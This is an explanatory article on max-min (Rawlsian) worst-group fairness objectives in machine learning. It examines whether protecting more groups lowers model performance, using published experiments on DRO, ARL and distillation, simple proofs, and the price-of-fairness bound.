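# Why protecting many groups can lower a model's performance under Rawlsian max-min objectives

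## Worst-group objectives and the claim about many groups

A max-min objective is the goal of training a machine-learning model to do as well as possible for whichever group of people it serves worst. It is also called minimax group fairness or Rawlsian fairness. The idea comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1999) judges social arrangements by how the least advantaged fare under them. Ordinary training aims at the best average result, and a model can reach a good average while failing a small group. For example, *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) describes speech recognisers that are highly accurate overall but have systematically high error on minority accents.

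Anyone who adopts a max-min objective has to decide which groups to protect and how many. Some researchers have warned that protecting many groups can lower the model's performance.

### Average training and max-min training

A model here is a rule that turns an input into a prediction, such as a photograph into a hair colour or a loan application into a forecast of repayment. Training selects one model f from a large class of candidates, such as all possible settings of a neural network's weights. The selection is based on a loss, a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. In the simplest case, the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. The average loss over a set of examples is then the error rate, and accuracy is one minus the error rate.

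A group is a set of people or examples whose average loss the developer measures separately. L_g(f) is the average loss of model f on group g. Groups may overlap, since the same person can belong to both "women" and "people over 60".

Average training, or empirical risk minimisation, chooses the model with the lowest average loss over all examples. If every example belongs to exactly one group, that average is the sum of each group's average loss multiplied by its share of the data. A group with 1 percent of the examples therefore gets 1 percent of the weight.

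The max-min objective drops the shares. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, first state it in terms of utility, meaning any measure of how well the model does for a group: choose the model whose lowest group utility is highest. They then restate it as a rule about losses:

min over f of max over g of L_g(f)

A worst-group objective selects the candidate model whose largest group loss is smallest. This "min-max" rule for losses is equivalent to a "max-min" rule for utilities if utility is accuracy and loss is the error rate. A group's utility is then 1 − L_g(f), so the group with the lowest utility is the group with the highest loss. In practice, developers train on a smooth loss such as cross-entropy, because accuracy changes in jumps that the usual training algorithms handle poorly. The equivalence is then only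 approximate, since the group with the highest cross-entropy may not be the one with the highest error rate.

A made-up example shows how the two objectives differ. Group 1 contains 90 percent of the people and group 2 contains the other 10 percent. The losses are error rates.

| Model | Loss on group 1 | Loss on group 2 | Average loss | Largest group loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.085 | 0.40 |
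| B | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.155 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.20 |

Average training leads to model A, but max-min training rules it out. Among 1,000 people, switching from A to B prevents 20 mistakes in group 2 but adds 90 in group 1. Overall accuracy falls from 91.5 to 84.5 percent, while worst-group accuracy rises from 60 to 80 percent.

Real trade-offs can be much smaller than that. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) trained networks to recognise hair colour in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They formed four groups by crossing hair colour with gender; the smallest, blond men, had 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. Their max-min method is called group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) because it trains against the worst reweighting of the named groups. With a strong penalty on large network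 weights, training on average loss gave 95.8 percent accuracy overall and 37.8 percent on the worst group, while group DRO gave 93.5 and 86.7 percent. Under the usual, weaker penalty, the two methods tied at 41.1 percent on the worst group because both networks had fitted the training photographs almost perfectly. A model with no loss on any training example satisfies both objectives, so the choice between them matters only when the model cannot fit every training example.

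Model C in the table has equal losses, but equality is not the max-min goal. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, follow the now common usage in which "egalitarian" fairness makes the gap between group losses small and "Rawlsian" fairness makes the largest loss small. A max-min objective therefore permits unequal losses. To get from B to C, a developer would have to make group 1 worse off with no benefit to group 2, which legal scholars and ethicists criticise as "levelling down". Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, observe that a max-min solution gives every group a loss no higher than the common loss of any equal-error solution.

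The same paper describes the training as a game between a learner and a regulator. The regulator starts by giving each group a weight equal to its share of the data, and the learner finds the model with the lowest weighted loss. The regulator then multiplies each group's weight by a factor that grows with that group's loss, and the learner trains again. After many rounds, the procedure returns a random mixture of all the models found. If the learner can solve each weighted problem exactly, coming within ε of the best possible worst-group loss on the training data takes ln K / (2ε²) rounds for K groups. For ε = 0.05, that is about 460 rounds with ten groups and about 1,380 with a thousand. This hundredfold increase in groups triples the number of rounds, so computing time is not an obvious reason to protect fewer groups.

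### What Rawls proposed

Rawls's book, first published in 1971, is about the basic structure of a society, meaning its constitution, economy and main institutions. His difference principle holds that inequalities in income, wealth and positions of authority are just only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged, and only within a framework that already secures equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity. For example, entrepreneurs may have better prospects than unskilled labourers if reducing the entrepreneurs' prospects would leave the labourers even worse off. Rawls compares the prospects of "representative" people in various social positions rather than particular individuals. The least advantaged are, roughly, the lowest income class. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence* gives unskilled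 workers, or people on half the median income, as his early examples.

Machine-learning researchers adapted this principle to trained models. The model replaces the basic structure, groups of users replace social positions, and, as Hashimoto and colleagues put it, predictive accuracy becomes the resource to allocate. The researchers also adapted Rawls's argument about stability. He thought that people at the bottom would have reason to support a society run on his principle, whereas users of a bad product can leave. In one simulation by Hashimoto and colleagues, two groups began with 1,000 users each and similar accuracy, and users quit in proportion to the errors they met. After 500 rounds of retraining on the remaining users to minimize average loss, one group had almost no users left.

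It is unclear how far Rawls's arguments support max-min objectives in machine learning. He applied the difference principle only to the basic structure of society and treated the question of which positions count separately. He also declined to call it the "maximin criterion", a name he reserved for a rule of choice under great uncertainty. His reasons for the principle concern citizens who cooperate over a lifetime, so they do not automatically apply to a toxicity filter. A max-min objective can still be sensible there, but it needs a defence suited to that use.

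### Ties and leximin

Models B and C have the same largest loss, so the plain max-min rule ranks them equally, even though B is better for group 1 and no worse for group 2. Leximin breaks such ties by comparing the models on the second-worst-off group, then the third-worst, and so on, so it ranks B above C. Rawls stated this rule as the "lexical difference principle" and expected it to matter little, because large gains for the better off would in practice always leave some way to help the worst off. That is less plausible for models. A group with noisy inputs may have the same high loss whatever the developer does, and a plain max-min objective then gives no guidance about the other groups.

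Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Lexicographically Fair Learning*, brought leximin into machine learning and found that small errors can change its results substantially. Suppose there are three groups and two models, one with losses of 0.50, 0.50 and 0, the other with 0.52, 0 and 0.50. Exact leximin selects the first model because its worst loss is lower. Now suppose the developer overestimates the lowest attainable worst loss by 0.01 and accepts 0.51. This permits choosing between the models by coin flip, which gives expected losses of 0.51, 0.25 and 0.25. The second-worst loss has halved, and the loss of the group best served by the first model has risen from 0 to 0.25. With more than three groups such effects compound, so Diana and colleagues had to build tolerance for error into the definition of leximin fairness.

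A less demanding way to break ties is to set a ceiling on every group's loss and choose the model with the lowest average loss among those that stay within it. The ceiling is also adjustable. According to the 2020 paper by Diana and colleagues, raising it slightly can sometimes greatly reduce overall error.

### The claim, and what could get worse

In *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, a survey of fairness methods for incomplete demographic data, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) warn that an excessive number of groups can significantly degrade a model under max-min fairness, citing a 2022 paper by Chai and colleagues. This means that, for the same task, training data and class of models, a model trained with a max-min objective over a great many groups can perform markedly worse than one trained over a handful.

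Intuitively, protecting more groups can lower a model's performance because each added group might be one that is hard for every available model. That group's loss would then stay the largest, and training would work on that group alone. Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues (2020) concede in *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness* that their objective may focus too much on a single group. They suggest blending each group's data with some data from the whole population, so that the average still influences training whichever group is worst.

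"Worse" could mean lower overall accuracy, lower worst-group accuracy or a need for more data, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Overall accuracy is the share of all examples the model gets right. A max-min objective gives up some of it by design whenever the groups' interests conflict, as in the move from A to B. But adding another group does not always lower accuracy further. For example, a third group might be too small to affect the averages and have a loss of 0.20 under model A and 0.45 under model B. Leaving C aside, the largest group loss would then be 0.40 for A and 0.45 for B. A developer using the max-min objective would go back to A, and overall accuracy would return to about 91.5 percent.

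Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group where it is least accurate. It depends on the list of groups as well as the model, so a fair comparison must score both models on the same list. Marchenko and Somov (2026) give two illustrations in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, a study of prompts, the written instructions given to a language model. In a test of toxicity detection in six languages, one prompt raised balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on toxic and harmless comments) by 6.1 percentage points on Amharic, initially the worst language. The worst-group score rose by only 2.4 points because German then had the lowest score. In another test, on whether one sentence contradicts another, they kept every prediction but divided the same examples into ten random groups. The number of statistically significant worst-group gains fell from 17 to zero because the smaller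 groups made the measurement noisier.

Data needs are the number of examples required before training losses reliably predict losses on new cases. A max-min objective needs reliable losses for every group, including the smallest. Abernethy and colleagues and Diana and colleagues both prove error bounds dominated by the size of the smallest group's sample. Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs that Sagawa and colleagues built, has 4,795 training examples, but only 56 are in its smallest group, waterbirds shown on land. Having too few examples can lower worst-group accuracy, which more data can fix, but a real conflict between groups remains however much data the developer collects.

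### Three ways to have more groups

The phrase "more groups" is similarly ambiguous. A developer may add a new group, such as speakers of a seventh language. The existing groups keep their members and their losses, but training must keep one more loss low. If the new group was also missing from the training data, the data change too, and any before-and-after comparison mixes the effect of the new objective with the effect of the new data.

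Splitting an existing group is different because the people stay the same. The group's loss is the weighted average of its parts' losses, so at least one part has a loss at least as high as the whole group's. Suppose group 2 in the table, which has a loss of 0.20 under model B, is split into halves with losses of 0.10 and 0.30. Worst-group accuracy falls from 80 to 70 percent, although no prediction has changed. Whether the split is worthwhile depends on how the group is divided. Splitting it by dialect may reveal a real failure, but differences between randomly chosen subgroups are mostly due to chance.

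Crossing attributes multiplies the number of groups. Two sexes, five racial categories and four age bands make 11 groups if the developer lists each attribute separately and lets the groups overlap, as the method of Diana and colleagues allows. They make 40 if the developer forms every combination, which Abernethy and colleagues describe as standard practice. A data set of 10,000 people then has an average of 250 per group, and far fewer in the rare combinations. But crossing also gives stronger protection. The loss for women as a whole is an average over the combinations that contain women, so a limit on the loss in every combination also limits the loss for women, whereas a limit for women as a whole guarantees little to older women of one particular race. The attributes need not be demographic. Sagawa and colleagues crossed the correct answer with a misleading cue, such as the type of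 bird with the background of the photograph.

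## What Chai and colleagues tested in 2022

The only source cited for the warning about too many groups is *Fairness without Demographics through Knowledge Distillation* (Chai, Jang and Wang, 2022), which compares ways of training a fair model when the developer has no demographic data. In its experiments, two max-min methods lowered overall accuracy on every task. Chai and colleagues did not vary the number of groups or make any claim about it.

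### From the paper to the survey

In their introduction, Chai and colleagues write that max-min fairness "tends to require similar utility over all groups", and that this could significantly lower accuracy. In their survey, Wang and colleagues give the same reason for their warning about an excessive number of groups. When they discuss the 2022 paper again later in the survey, they repeat the point about similar utility but don't mention the number of groups. The claim about the number of groups therefore seems to be their own inference. It is a natural one, since each extra group would add a condition for the model to meet. But it depends on the premise that max-min requires similar utility, and Lahoti and colleagues say explicitly that max-min permits inequalities.

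The survey's formula may explain the confusion. Wang and colleagues define Rawlsian fairness as making the variance of the groups' utilities as small as possible:

min over f of Var over g of U_g(f)

Here U_g(f) is the average utility of model f for group g. The formula measures how equal the groups' utilities are, not how well off the worst-off group is. In the earlier example, model C, where both groups have a loss of 0.20, scores better than model B, where group 1 has a loss of only 0.15. A coin toss, with a loss of 0.50 for everyone, would score as well as C.

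This danger also arises in practice. In *Towards Harmless Rawlsian Fairness Regardless of Demographic Prior*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained models to have low variance in loss across individual examples. When they removed some of the safeguards for the average loss, models on two data sets sometimes collapsed into "uniform" classifiers, whose predictions all lie close to the decision boundary.

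Under the variance formula, adding groups could easily lower performance in the way the survey describes. Suppose 20 groups can have an error rate of 10 percent, but a 21st cannot get below 40 percent. The variance reaches zero only if the first 20 groups' error rates also rise to at least 40 percent, whereas a max-min objective allows them to stay at 10 percent.

### Chi-square DRO

Chai and colleagues tested two methods for optimizing a max-min objective without group labels. Hashimoto and colleagues devised the older method, which is related to group DRO but reweights individual examples instead of named groups.

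The developer first chooses α, the smallest share of the population that a group worth protecting might make up. Training then has to allow for every reweighting of the data within a set distance of the original. This distance, the chi-square divergence, is the average of (w − 1)² over the original data, where w is the factor by which the reweighting multiplies an example's share. Hashimoto and colleagues set the limit at (1/α − 1)², which is 16 for α = 0.2. They prove that the highest average loss under any permitted reweighting is at least as high as the average loss of any group with a share of α or more. Reducing that highest loss therefore lowers an upper bound on every such group's loss, whoever its members are.

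The limit of 16 is loose enough to let all the weight fall on as little as one seventeenth of the data. Putting it all on one fifth gives a distance of only 4.

In practice the developer does not have to search through reweightings, because the same objective has a simpler form with a threshold η:

C × √(average of max(loss − η, 0)²) + η

The constant C grows as α shrinks. Examples with a loss below η contribute nothing to the average, and each of the others contributes the square of the amount by which its loss exceeds η. With η = 0.5, losses of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.5 contribute 0, 0.04 and 1, so the third example counts 25 times as much as the second. The developer trains a model for one value of η, then uses binary search to try other values and make the whole expression as small as possible.

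In the method's first test with people, Hashimoto and colleagues built autocomplete systems from tweets and asked workers to retype other tweets using these systems. The method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 on a five-point scale among workers who had tweets in African-American English. But the researchers warned that a mislabelled example has a high loss, so the method can easily treat it as a member of a minority. They also called the method unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminality or admissions, because the high-loss minorities it protects may not be the groups that have suffered discrimination.

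### Adversarially reweighted learning

Lahoti and colleagues tried to deal with mislabelled examples by protecting fewer groups. They reasoned that membership of a real group usually correlates with features in the data, as race does with postcode, whereas labelling mistakes are scattered. Their method, adversarially reweighted learning (ARL), protects only groups that a second network can identify from an example's features and correct label.

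The first network, the learner, makes the predictions. The second, the adversary, gives each example i a number f_i between 0 and 1, which determines the example's weight:

1 + n × f_i / (sum of f over all n examples)

Every weight is at least 1, so every example keeps some influence. The average weight is 2. Training alternates between the two networks, adjusting the learner to reduce the weighted loss and then the adversary to increase it. The adversary ends up putting high weights on regions of the data where the learner makes many errors.

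The more flexible the adversary, the finer those regions can be. A very flexible one could single out individual outliers, which would give the method the same weakness as chi-square DRO. Lahoti and colleagues got the best results on their small data sets from a linear adversary, which adds up weighted features. Chai and colleagues also used a linear adversary.

Lahoti and colleagues deliberately flipped some labels in the Adult data set, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and ran chi-square DRO with α = 0.2. DRO and the method it was compared with did about equally well for women until the share of wrong labels passed 0.2, and then DRO's performance fell sharply. Above that level, there are enough mislabeled examples to count as a protected group by themselves.

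### Soft labels from an overfitted teacher

Chai and colleagues proposed replacing the max-min objective with knowledge distillation, a technique in which a small "student" network learns from the outputs of a large "teacher". They first train the teacher until it overfits the training data, then convert its outputs into probabilities, called soft labels. They train the student on a mixture of these and the correct labels. For example, if the correct label is 1 and the teacher's probability is 0.7, an equal mixture gives the student a target of 0.85.

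This changes how much each example matters. Let a be the share of the soft label in the mixture, y the correct label, t the teacher's probability for class 1, and m the student's score for class 1 minus its score for class 0. Switching from the correct label to the mixture changes the student's loss on the example by

a × (y − t) × m

When y is 1, the change is positive if the student is right and negative if it is wrong, and it is larger when the teacher is unsure. Chai and colleagues interpret this as a reweighting in which difficult examples that the student already classifies correctly gain weight and misclassified ones lose it. Chi-square DRO does nearly the reverse, since it gives more weight to examples with high losses, and misclassified examples have the highest losses.

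A preliminary test suggested that softer labels could help. The new Adult data set, a reconstruction of Adult, records actual incomes, so Chai and colleagues could replace the yes-or-no label with a graded one based on how far a person's income was from $50,000. The equalized-odds gap, which measures how differently a model errs across groups, fell from 13.22 to 10.13 percent between racial groups. Accuracy barely changed, from 85.19 to 85.14 percent. Graded labels drawn at random on the correct side of the threshold left the gap at 13.15 percent, so softening the labels was not enough by itself.

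### Accuracies and gaps

Chai and colleagues used three data sets in their main experiments. COMPAS contains records of criminal defendants and is used to predict who will reoffend within two years; they kept the 6,150 Black and white defendants. New Adult has 49,531 people. CelebA has 202,599 photographs, which the researchers used for two tasks, predicting whether a face counts as attractive and predicting gender. They ran each method five times and randomly split the data again each time, with 50 percent for training, 10 percent for validation and 40 percent for testing.

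They measured the models' accuracy and two kinds of gap between groups. Disparate impact compares how often the groups receive a positive prediction. Equalized odds compares these rates separately for people whose correct label is positive and people whose correct label is negative, so it reflects differences in error rates. Smaller gaps are better. Each cell below gives the accuracy, then the equalized-odds gap, both in percent. The plain student learned from the correct labels by average training, and the distilled student is the version whose soft labels were made by linearly converting the teacher's outputs.

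| Task (groups compared) | Plain student | Chi-square DRO | ARL | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (race) | 64.13 / 38.34 | 62.67 / 30.43 | 63.23 / 29.46 | 63.34 / 20.31 |
| COMPAS (sex) | 64.13 / 20.25 | 62.67 / 18.75 | 63.23 / 19.14 | 63.34 / 15.13 |
| New Adult (race) | 85.42 / 14.43 | 82.64 / 13.69 | 83.37 / 14.02 | 84.27 / 10.57 |
| New Adult (gender) | 85.42 / 18.82 | 82.64 / 17.63 | 83.37 / 16.52 | 84.27 / 11.59 |
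| CelebA, attractiveness (gender) | 81.67 / 26.42 | 76.62 / 23.26 | 77.14 / 21.41 | 80.76 / 10.62 |
| CelebA, gender (age) | 90.43 / 17.32 | 74.46 / 16.45 | 84.27 / 15.54 | 89.42 / 9.64 |

Both methods lowered accuracy, but by widely varying amounts. The loss was 1.5 percentage points on COMPAS and 16 points on gender classification with chi-square DRO, and between 0.9 and 6.2 points with ARL. Chai and colleagues conclude that neither method notably improved fairness. Most of the table supports this conclusion, but in the first row, the equalized-odds gap between Black and white defendants fell by about 8 points under DRO and 9 under ARL. The standard deviations for these gaps were roughly 2 to 3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the drops.

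COMPAS is also an odd test for chi-square DRO, whose inventors had advised against using it to predict criminality. The teacher's accuracy on COMPAS, which the table leaves out, is puzzling because at 84.41 percent it is some 20 points above every student's. An overfitted network should do worse on new cases, so this figure may be its accuracy on the training data.

### Worst-group accuracy

The larger problem is that Chai and colleagues do not report worst-group accuracy, which a max-min objective is meant to raise. The gap between groups is no substitute, because it can grow while the worst group improves. If two groups go from accuracies of 70 and 60 percent to 80 and 65, the worst group gains 5 points and the gap also grows by 5. Narrowing the gap can also leave the worst group worse off. Lahoti and colleagues tested a method that penalises gaps in false-positive rates, and on the Adult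 dataset it lowered the worst group's AUC from 0.867 under average training to 0.835. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Lahoti and colleagues did report worst-group scores for chi-square DRO and ARL, as did Wang, Li and colleagues. *Fairness without Demographics through Learning Graph of Gradients* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports them too, and also uses BNP, a data set of insurance claims. Each cell below gives the score for everyone, then the score for the worst group, in percent.

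| Study and data | Score | Average training | Chi-square DRO | ARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lahoti and colleagues, Adult | AUC | 89.8 / 86.7 | 87.4 / 84.3 | 90.7 / 88.1 |
| Lahoti and colleagues, COMPAS | AUC | 74.8 / 67.4 | 61.9 / 57.2 | 74.3 / 65.8 |
| Wang, Li and colleagues, Adult | Accuracy | 84.7 / 80.2 | 74.4 / 69.8 | 84.6 / 80.1 |
| Wang, Li and colleagues, CelebA | Accuracy | 92.8 / 89.8 | 84.0 / 82.2 | 93.3 / 89.8 |
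| Luo and colleagues, COMPAS | AUC | 64.3 / 41.1 | 56.1 / 44.2 | 56.2 / 44.3 |
| Luo and colleagues, BNP | AUC | 73.3 / 48.3 | 68.6 / 49.1 | 68.8 / 48.9 |

Chi-square DRO lowered the overall score every time, so other studies agree with Chai and colleagues on this point. In four of the six rows, it also lowered the score of the worst group, which it is meant to raise. ARL's results were less consistent. It improved both scores on Adult in one study, changed little in another, and lowered overall AUC on COMPAS by 8 points in the third.

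Part of the disagreement probably comes from how each team picked its final models. Lahoti and colleagues chose settings by overall AUC, without group information. When they tuned chi-square DRO this way instead of by its inventors' rule, its overall AUC on COMPAS rose from 61.9 to 69.9 and its worst-group AUC from 57.2 to 61.6. Luo and colleagues stopped training when the worst group's validation score no longer improved, which favours that group over the average. Their worst groups still have AUCs below 50, which is worse than random ranking, so those groups may be small and their scores noisy.

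### Groups without names

The experiments give the survey's reading some indirect support, because neither method receives a list of groups. Chi-square DRO has to protect every set of examples that meets the minimum share, α. Among ten people, with α = 0.2, there are 1,013 sets of two or more, and the number is vastly larger in a training set of thousands. ARL protects a narrower family, the groups that its adversary can represent. If protecting more groups lowers accuracy, chi-square DRO should lose more accuracy than ARL, and it did on all four of Chai and colleagues' tasks.

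Chai and colleagues' comparison cannot isolate the effect of the number of groups, because the two methods also differ in how they weight examples. Chi-square DRO ignores every example below its threshold, while ARL gives every example a weight of at least 1. Chai and colleagues also do not report the minimum group share they used, and a smaller share would have admitted more groups.

A regression experiment by Wang, Li and colleagues shows the problem more clearly. They trained models to output a number for a yes-or-no outcome, scored by squared error, and gave chi-square DRO the true share of the smallest group. On a data set about law students, average training had a mean error of 0.129 overall and 0.198 for the worst group. Chi-square DRO had 0.249 overall and 0.250 for the worst group, so the gap between groups nearly vanished, but every group had a higher error. A model that outputs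 0.5 for everyone would have almost exactly the same errors.

This outcome makes sense for a method that protects nearly every possible set of people. If the model makes definite predictions, some set will consist largely of people it gets wrong, and noncommittal predictions limit the loss on all such sets at once. Protecting hidden groups can therefore make a model much worse. This reasoning does not apply in the same way when a developer protects speakers of ten named languages, because who belongs to those groups does not depend on the model's mistakes.

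### Whether the accuracy loss is avoidable

Wang, Li and colleagues asked how much fairer a model can be made without raising its average loss. Their method, VFair, searches the models with the lowest possible average loss for the one with the smallest spread of losses. Each training step combines an update that lowers the average with one that lowers the spread. If the two conflict, the method gives the first enough extra weight that the combined step does not raise the average.

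Evening out the losses worked in regression. On COMPAS, with reoffending treated as a number to predict, the average error stayed at about 0.23, while the worst group's error fell from 0.245 to 0.238 and the largest gap between groups shrank from 0.025 to 0.009. In classification, the gains mostly disappeared. Worst-group accuracy rose from 63.2 to 63.9 percent on COMPAS, from 80.2 to 80.4 on Adult, and from 74.5 to 75.3 on the law-student data, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Accuracy depends only on which side of the cutoff a prediction falls. Predictions of 0.6 and 0.9 are both correct if the answer is yes, so evening out the losses may not change any classifications. CelebA was an exception, with worst-group accuracy rising from 89.8 to 91.1 percent and overall accuracy also rising slightly. Wang, Li and colleagues suggest that more good solutions were available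 to the larger image model.

Keeping the average intact is a fairly weak guarantee, since one group can still lose what another gains. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) adopts a stricter condition: no group may have a higher loss than it had under the baseline model. This rules out a "race to the bottom", in which groups become equal because results get worse for all of them. Using more than one model can make the condition easier to meet. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) describes a system that learns to divide people into groups and trains a separate classifier for each. Separate classifiers avoid trade-offs between groups, but each has fewer examples to learn from.

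Luo and colleagues kept a single model and changed how the training examples were weighted. Their method links each example to others that would change the model in a similar way during training, then computes the example's weight from itself and these neighbours. This makes a single mislabelled record less likely to receive a very large weight. On COMPAS, the method reached a worst-group AUC of 44.9 percent and an overall AUC of 57.2 percent, both slightly better than chi-square DRO and ARL. Training for average performance still reached 64.3 percent overall, so most of the drop in overall AUC remained.

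Some loss can occur even when the groups are identified. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) reports a test of group DRO on toxic comments, with scores for eight identities mentioned in them. For all eight, the model became better at telling harmless comments about the group from toxic comments about other things. It became worse at recognising toxic comments about every group for which the researchers could measure this. Overall AUC fell by roughly 0.01, far less than chi-square DRO lost in most of the studies above, though the data and models differ too much for a direct comparison. The damage to the model's probabilities was greater. On comments that did not mention the identity in question, the average gap between predicted and actual rates of toxicity rose from 0.010 to 0.118. Group DRO made this gap similar across groups by making the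 probabilities unreliable for all of them.

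## Proofs about adding groups when the data are unlimited

With unlimited data, a developer would know exactly how well every available model does on every group. Sampling error, which makes results for small groups unreliable, would disappear, so any harm from extra groups would come from conflicts between groups. In this setting, adding or splitting groups provably never lowers the smallest attainable worst-group loss. Overall loss can go up or down, and under some conditions extra groups make no difference.

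### Worst-group loss cannot fall

For a list of groups G, let V(G) be the lowest worst-group loss that any available model can reach:

V(G) = min over f of max over g in G of L_g(f)

Suppose a developer adds a group to the list. Each model's worst-group loss is then the largest of the same losses plus one more, so it rises or stays the same. V(G), the lowest worst-group loss among the models, therefore also rises or stays the same.

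Splitting a group works in much the same way, because at least one part always has a loss at least as high as the whole group's. Replacing a group with its parts therefore cannot lower any model's worst-group loss or V(G). Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026) use the same fact in reverse in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, where merging groups makes max-min a weaker requirement.

When a question has two possible answers, V(G) cannot rise above 0.5, because tossing a coin gives every group an expected error rate of 0.5, however many groups there are.

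When a model is retrained for a longer list of groups, it does at least as well as the old model for the worst group on that list, because it was trained to improve that score. The proof therefore does not mean that retraining harms the groups on the longer list. For the worst group on the shorter list, the retrained model does no better than the old one and may do worse.

### Overall loss can rise or fall

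Suppose a population consists of equal thirds, A, B and C. The developer first treats B and C as a single group and later splits them. The table gives the losses of three made-up models.

| Model | A | B | C | B and C together | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.315 | 0.313 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.310 | 0.240 |

If only models 1 and 2 are available, the max-min objective selects model 1 before the split, because its worst-group loss is 0.30 and model 2's is 0.315. After the split, model 1's worst-group loss is 0.50, on C, so the objective selects model 2. Overall loss rises from 0.30 to 0.313.

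If the choice is between models 1 and 3, the objective again selects model 1 before the split, by a margin of 0.01. Once B and C are separate groups, the objective selects model 3 because model 1 does badly on C, and this time overall loss falls from 0.30 to 0.24. Allowing random mixtures of models hardly changes either result.

Overall loss could fall only because the two-group objective had already raised it above its minimum. If the whole population is one group, max-min training is the same as average training, which minimizes overall loss by definition. Moving from one group to several therefore never lowers overall loss. Once there are several groups, the effect of adding more depends on which models are available and how the new groups divide the population.

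### The price of fairness

In *The Price of Fairness*, Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011) worked out how large the loss can become when a planner divides scarce resources among n self-interested "players". The price of fairness is the share of total utility lost by choosing the fair allocation instead of the one with the largest total. Their max-min rule breaks ties as leximin does.

The main theorem has two assumptions. Every player must have the same maximum utility, meaning the most that player could get if the planner ignored everyone else. The set of achievable utilities must also be convex, so that any average of two achievable outcomes is achievable too, and compact, a technical condition which ensures that the best outcomes exist. The price of max-min fairness is then at most

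1 − 4n/(n + 1)²

The proof starts by scaling utilities so that each player's maximum is 1. Let φ be the highest utility level that all n players can reach at the same time. The max-min total is then at least nφ. Convexity guarantees that some set of non-negative weights, which sum to 1, gives every achievable outcome a weighted total of at most φ. Since each player can reach a utility of 1, no single weight exceeds φ.

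Compared with the ideal of giving everyone 1, any outcome has a weighted shortfall of at least 1 − φ. Because no weight exceeds φ, the unweighted shortfall is at least (1 − φ)/φ. The largest possible total is therefore n + 1 − 1/φ. Dividing nφ by this total gives the share that remains under max-min. This share is smallest when φ = 2/(n + 1), where it equals 4n/(n + 1)².

Bertsimas and colleagues compare max-min with proportional fairness, which maximises the product of the players' utilities. Under proportional fairness, a transfer is justified if it raises one player's utility by a larger percentage than it lowers another's. With n players, this rule loses at most a fraction 1 − (2√n − 1)/n of the maximum total utility.

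| Players | Highest price of max-min fairness | Bound for proportional fairness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 9% |
| 4 | 36% | 25% |
| 9 | 64% | 44% |
| 100 | 96% | 81% |

The max-min bound is tight, meaning that for every n there is a problem that reaches it. One example is a communications network with three links in a row, each with a capacity of 1. Three short flows use one link each, and two long flows use all three. Each flow's utility is its transmission rate. The largest total is 3, which the network reaches by giving all the capacity to the short flows. Under max-min, each link carries three flows at a rate of 1/3, so the five flows have a total of 5/3. This is 44 percent less than the largest total, which matches the bound for five players.

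Proportional fairness reduces the total rate less than max-min does because it accounts for how much capacity the long flows use. With three short flows and six long ones, it gives each short flow 1/3 and each long flow 1/9. The total is again 5/3 instead of 3. Max-min would give all nine flows 1/7, for a total of about 1.29.

The percentage lost to max-min fairness can rise with the number of players even when the total also rises. With k links, k short flows and k − 1 long flows, the max-min total is 2 − 1/k, which increases from 1.5 with three flows to 1.98 with 99. The percentage lost rises because the largest possible total, k, grows much faster. The theorem therefore limits the loss for a given number of players, but it does not show that adding a player lowers the total.

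### How closely classification fits the theorem

To apply the theorem to a classifier, we can treat groups of equal size as the players and accuracy as their utility. Total utility then corresponds to overall accuracy. If the groups differ in size, the total no longer matches overall accuracy, because it gives a small group as much weight as a large one.

The convexity assumption holds if the developer may choose at random between models, as in the training game of Diana and colleagues. Without convexity, max-min can sacrifice almost all of the total utility even with only two players. Bertsimas and colleagues describe a planner who can either give everything to one player, producing utilities of 1 and 0, or split the resources, giving each player a tiny utility ε. Max-min requires the split, which lowers total utility from 1 to 2ε, so the price of fairness is 1 − 2ε.

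Accuracy also has a lower bound that bandwidth lacks. On a yes-or-no question, a coin toss gives every group 50 percent accuracy, so the max-min model's overall accuracy never falls below 50 percent. Max-min training therefore loses at most half of the accuracy that average training would reach, which rules out the 96 percent loss in the table.

Adding groups can still lower overall accuracy by almost half. Suppose 100 equally large groups have identical features, and the right answer is "yes" for everyone in 99 of them and "no" for everyone in the last. Average training produces a model that always answers "yes", which is 99 percent accurate. If all 100 groups are protected, the max-min solution is a coin toss, which is 50 percent accurate. If the developer instead merges the groups into two halves, always answering "yes" is 100 percent accurate for one half and 98 percent for the other,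 and that model is also the max-min solution. Going from two groups to 100 therefore lowers overall accuracy from 99 to 50 percent, even though the people and the available models are the same.

This collapse occurs when a split isolates people whose interests conflict with everyone else's, and the number of groups alone does not cause it. If the developer divided the same population into 100 large groups at random, the answer would be "no" for about 1 percent of the people in each group, and max-min training would still answer "yes".

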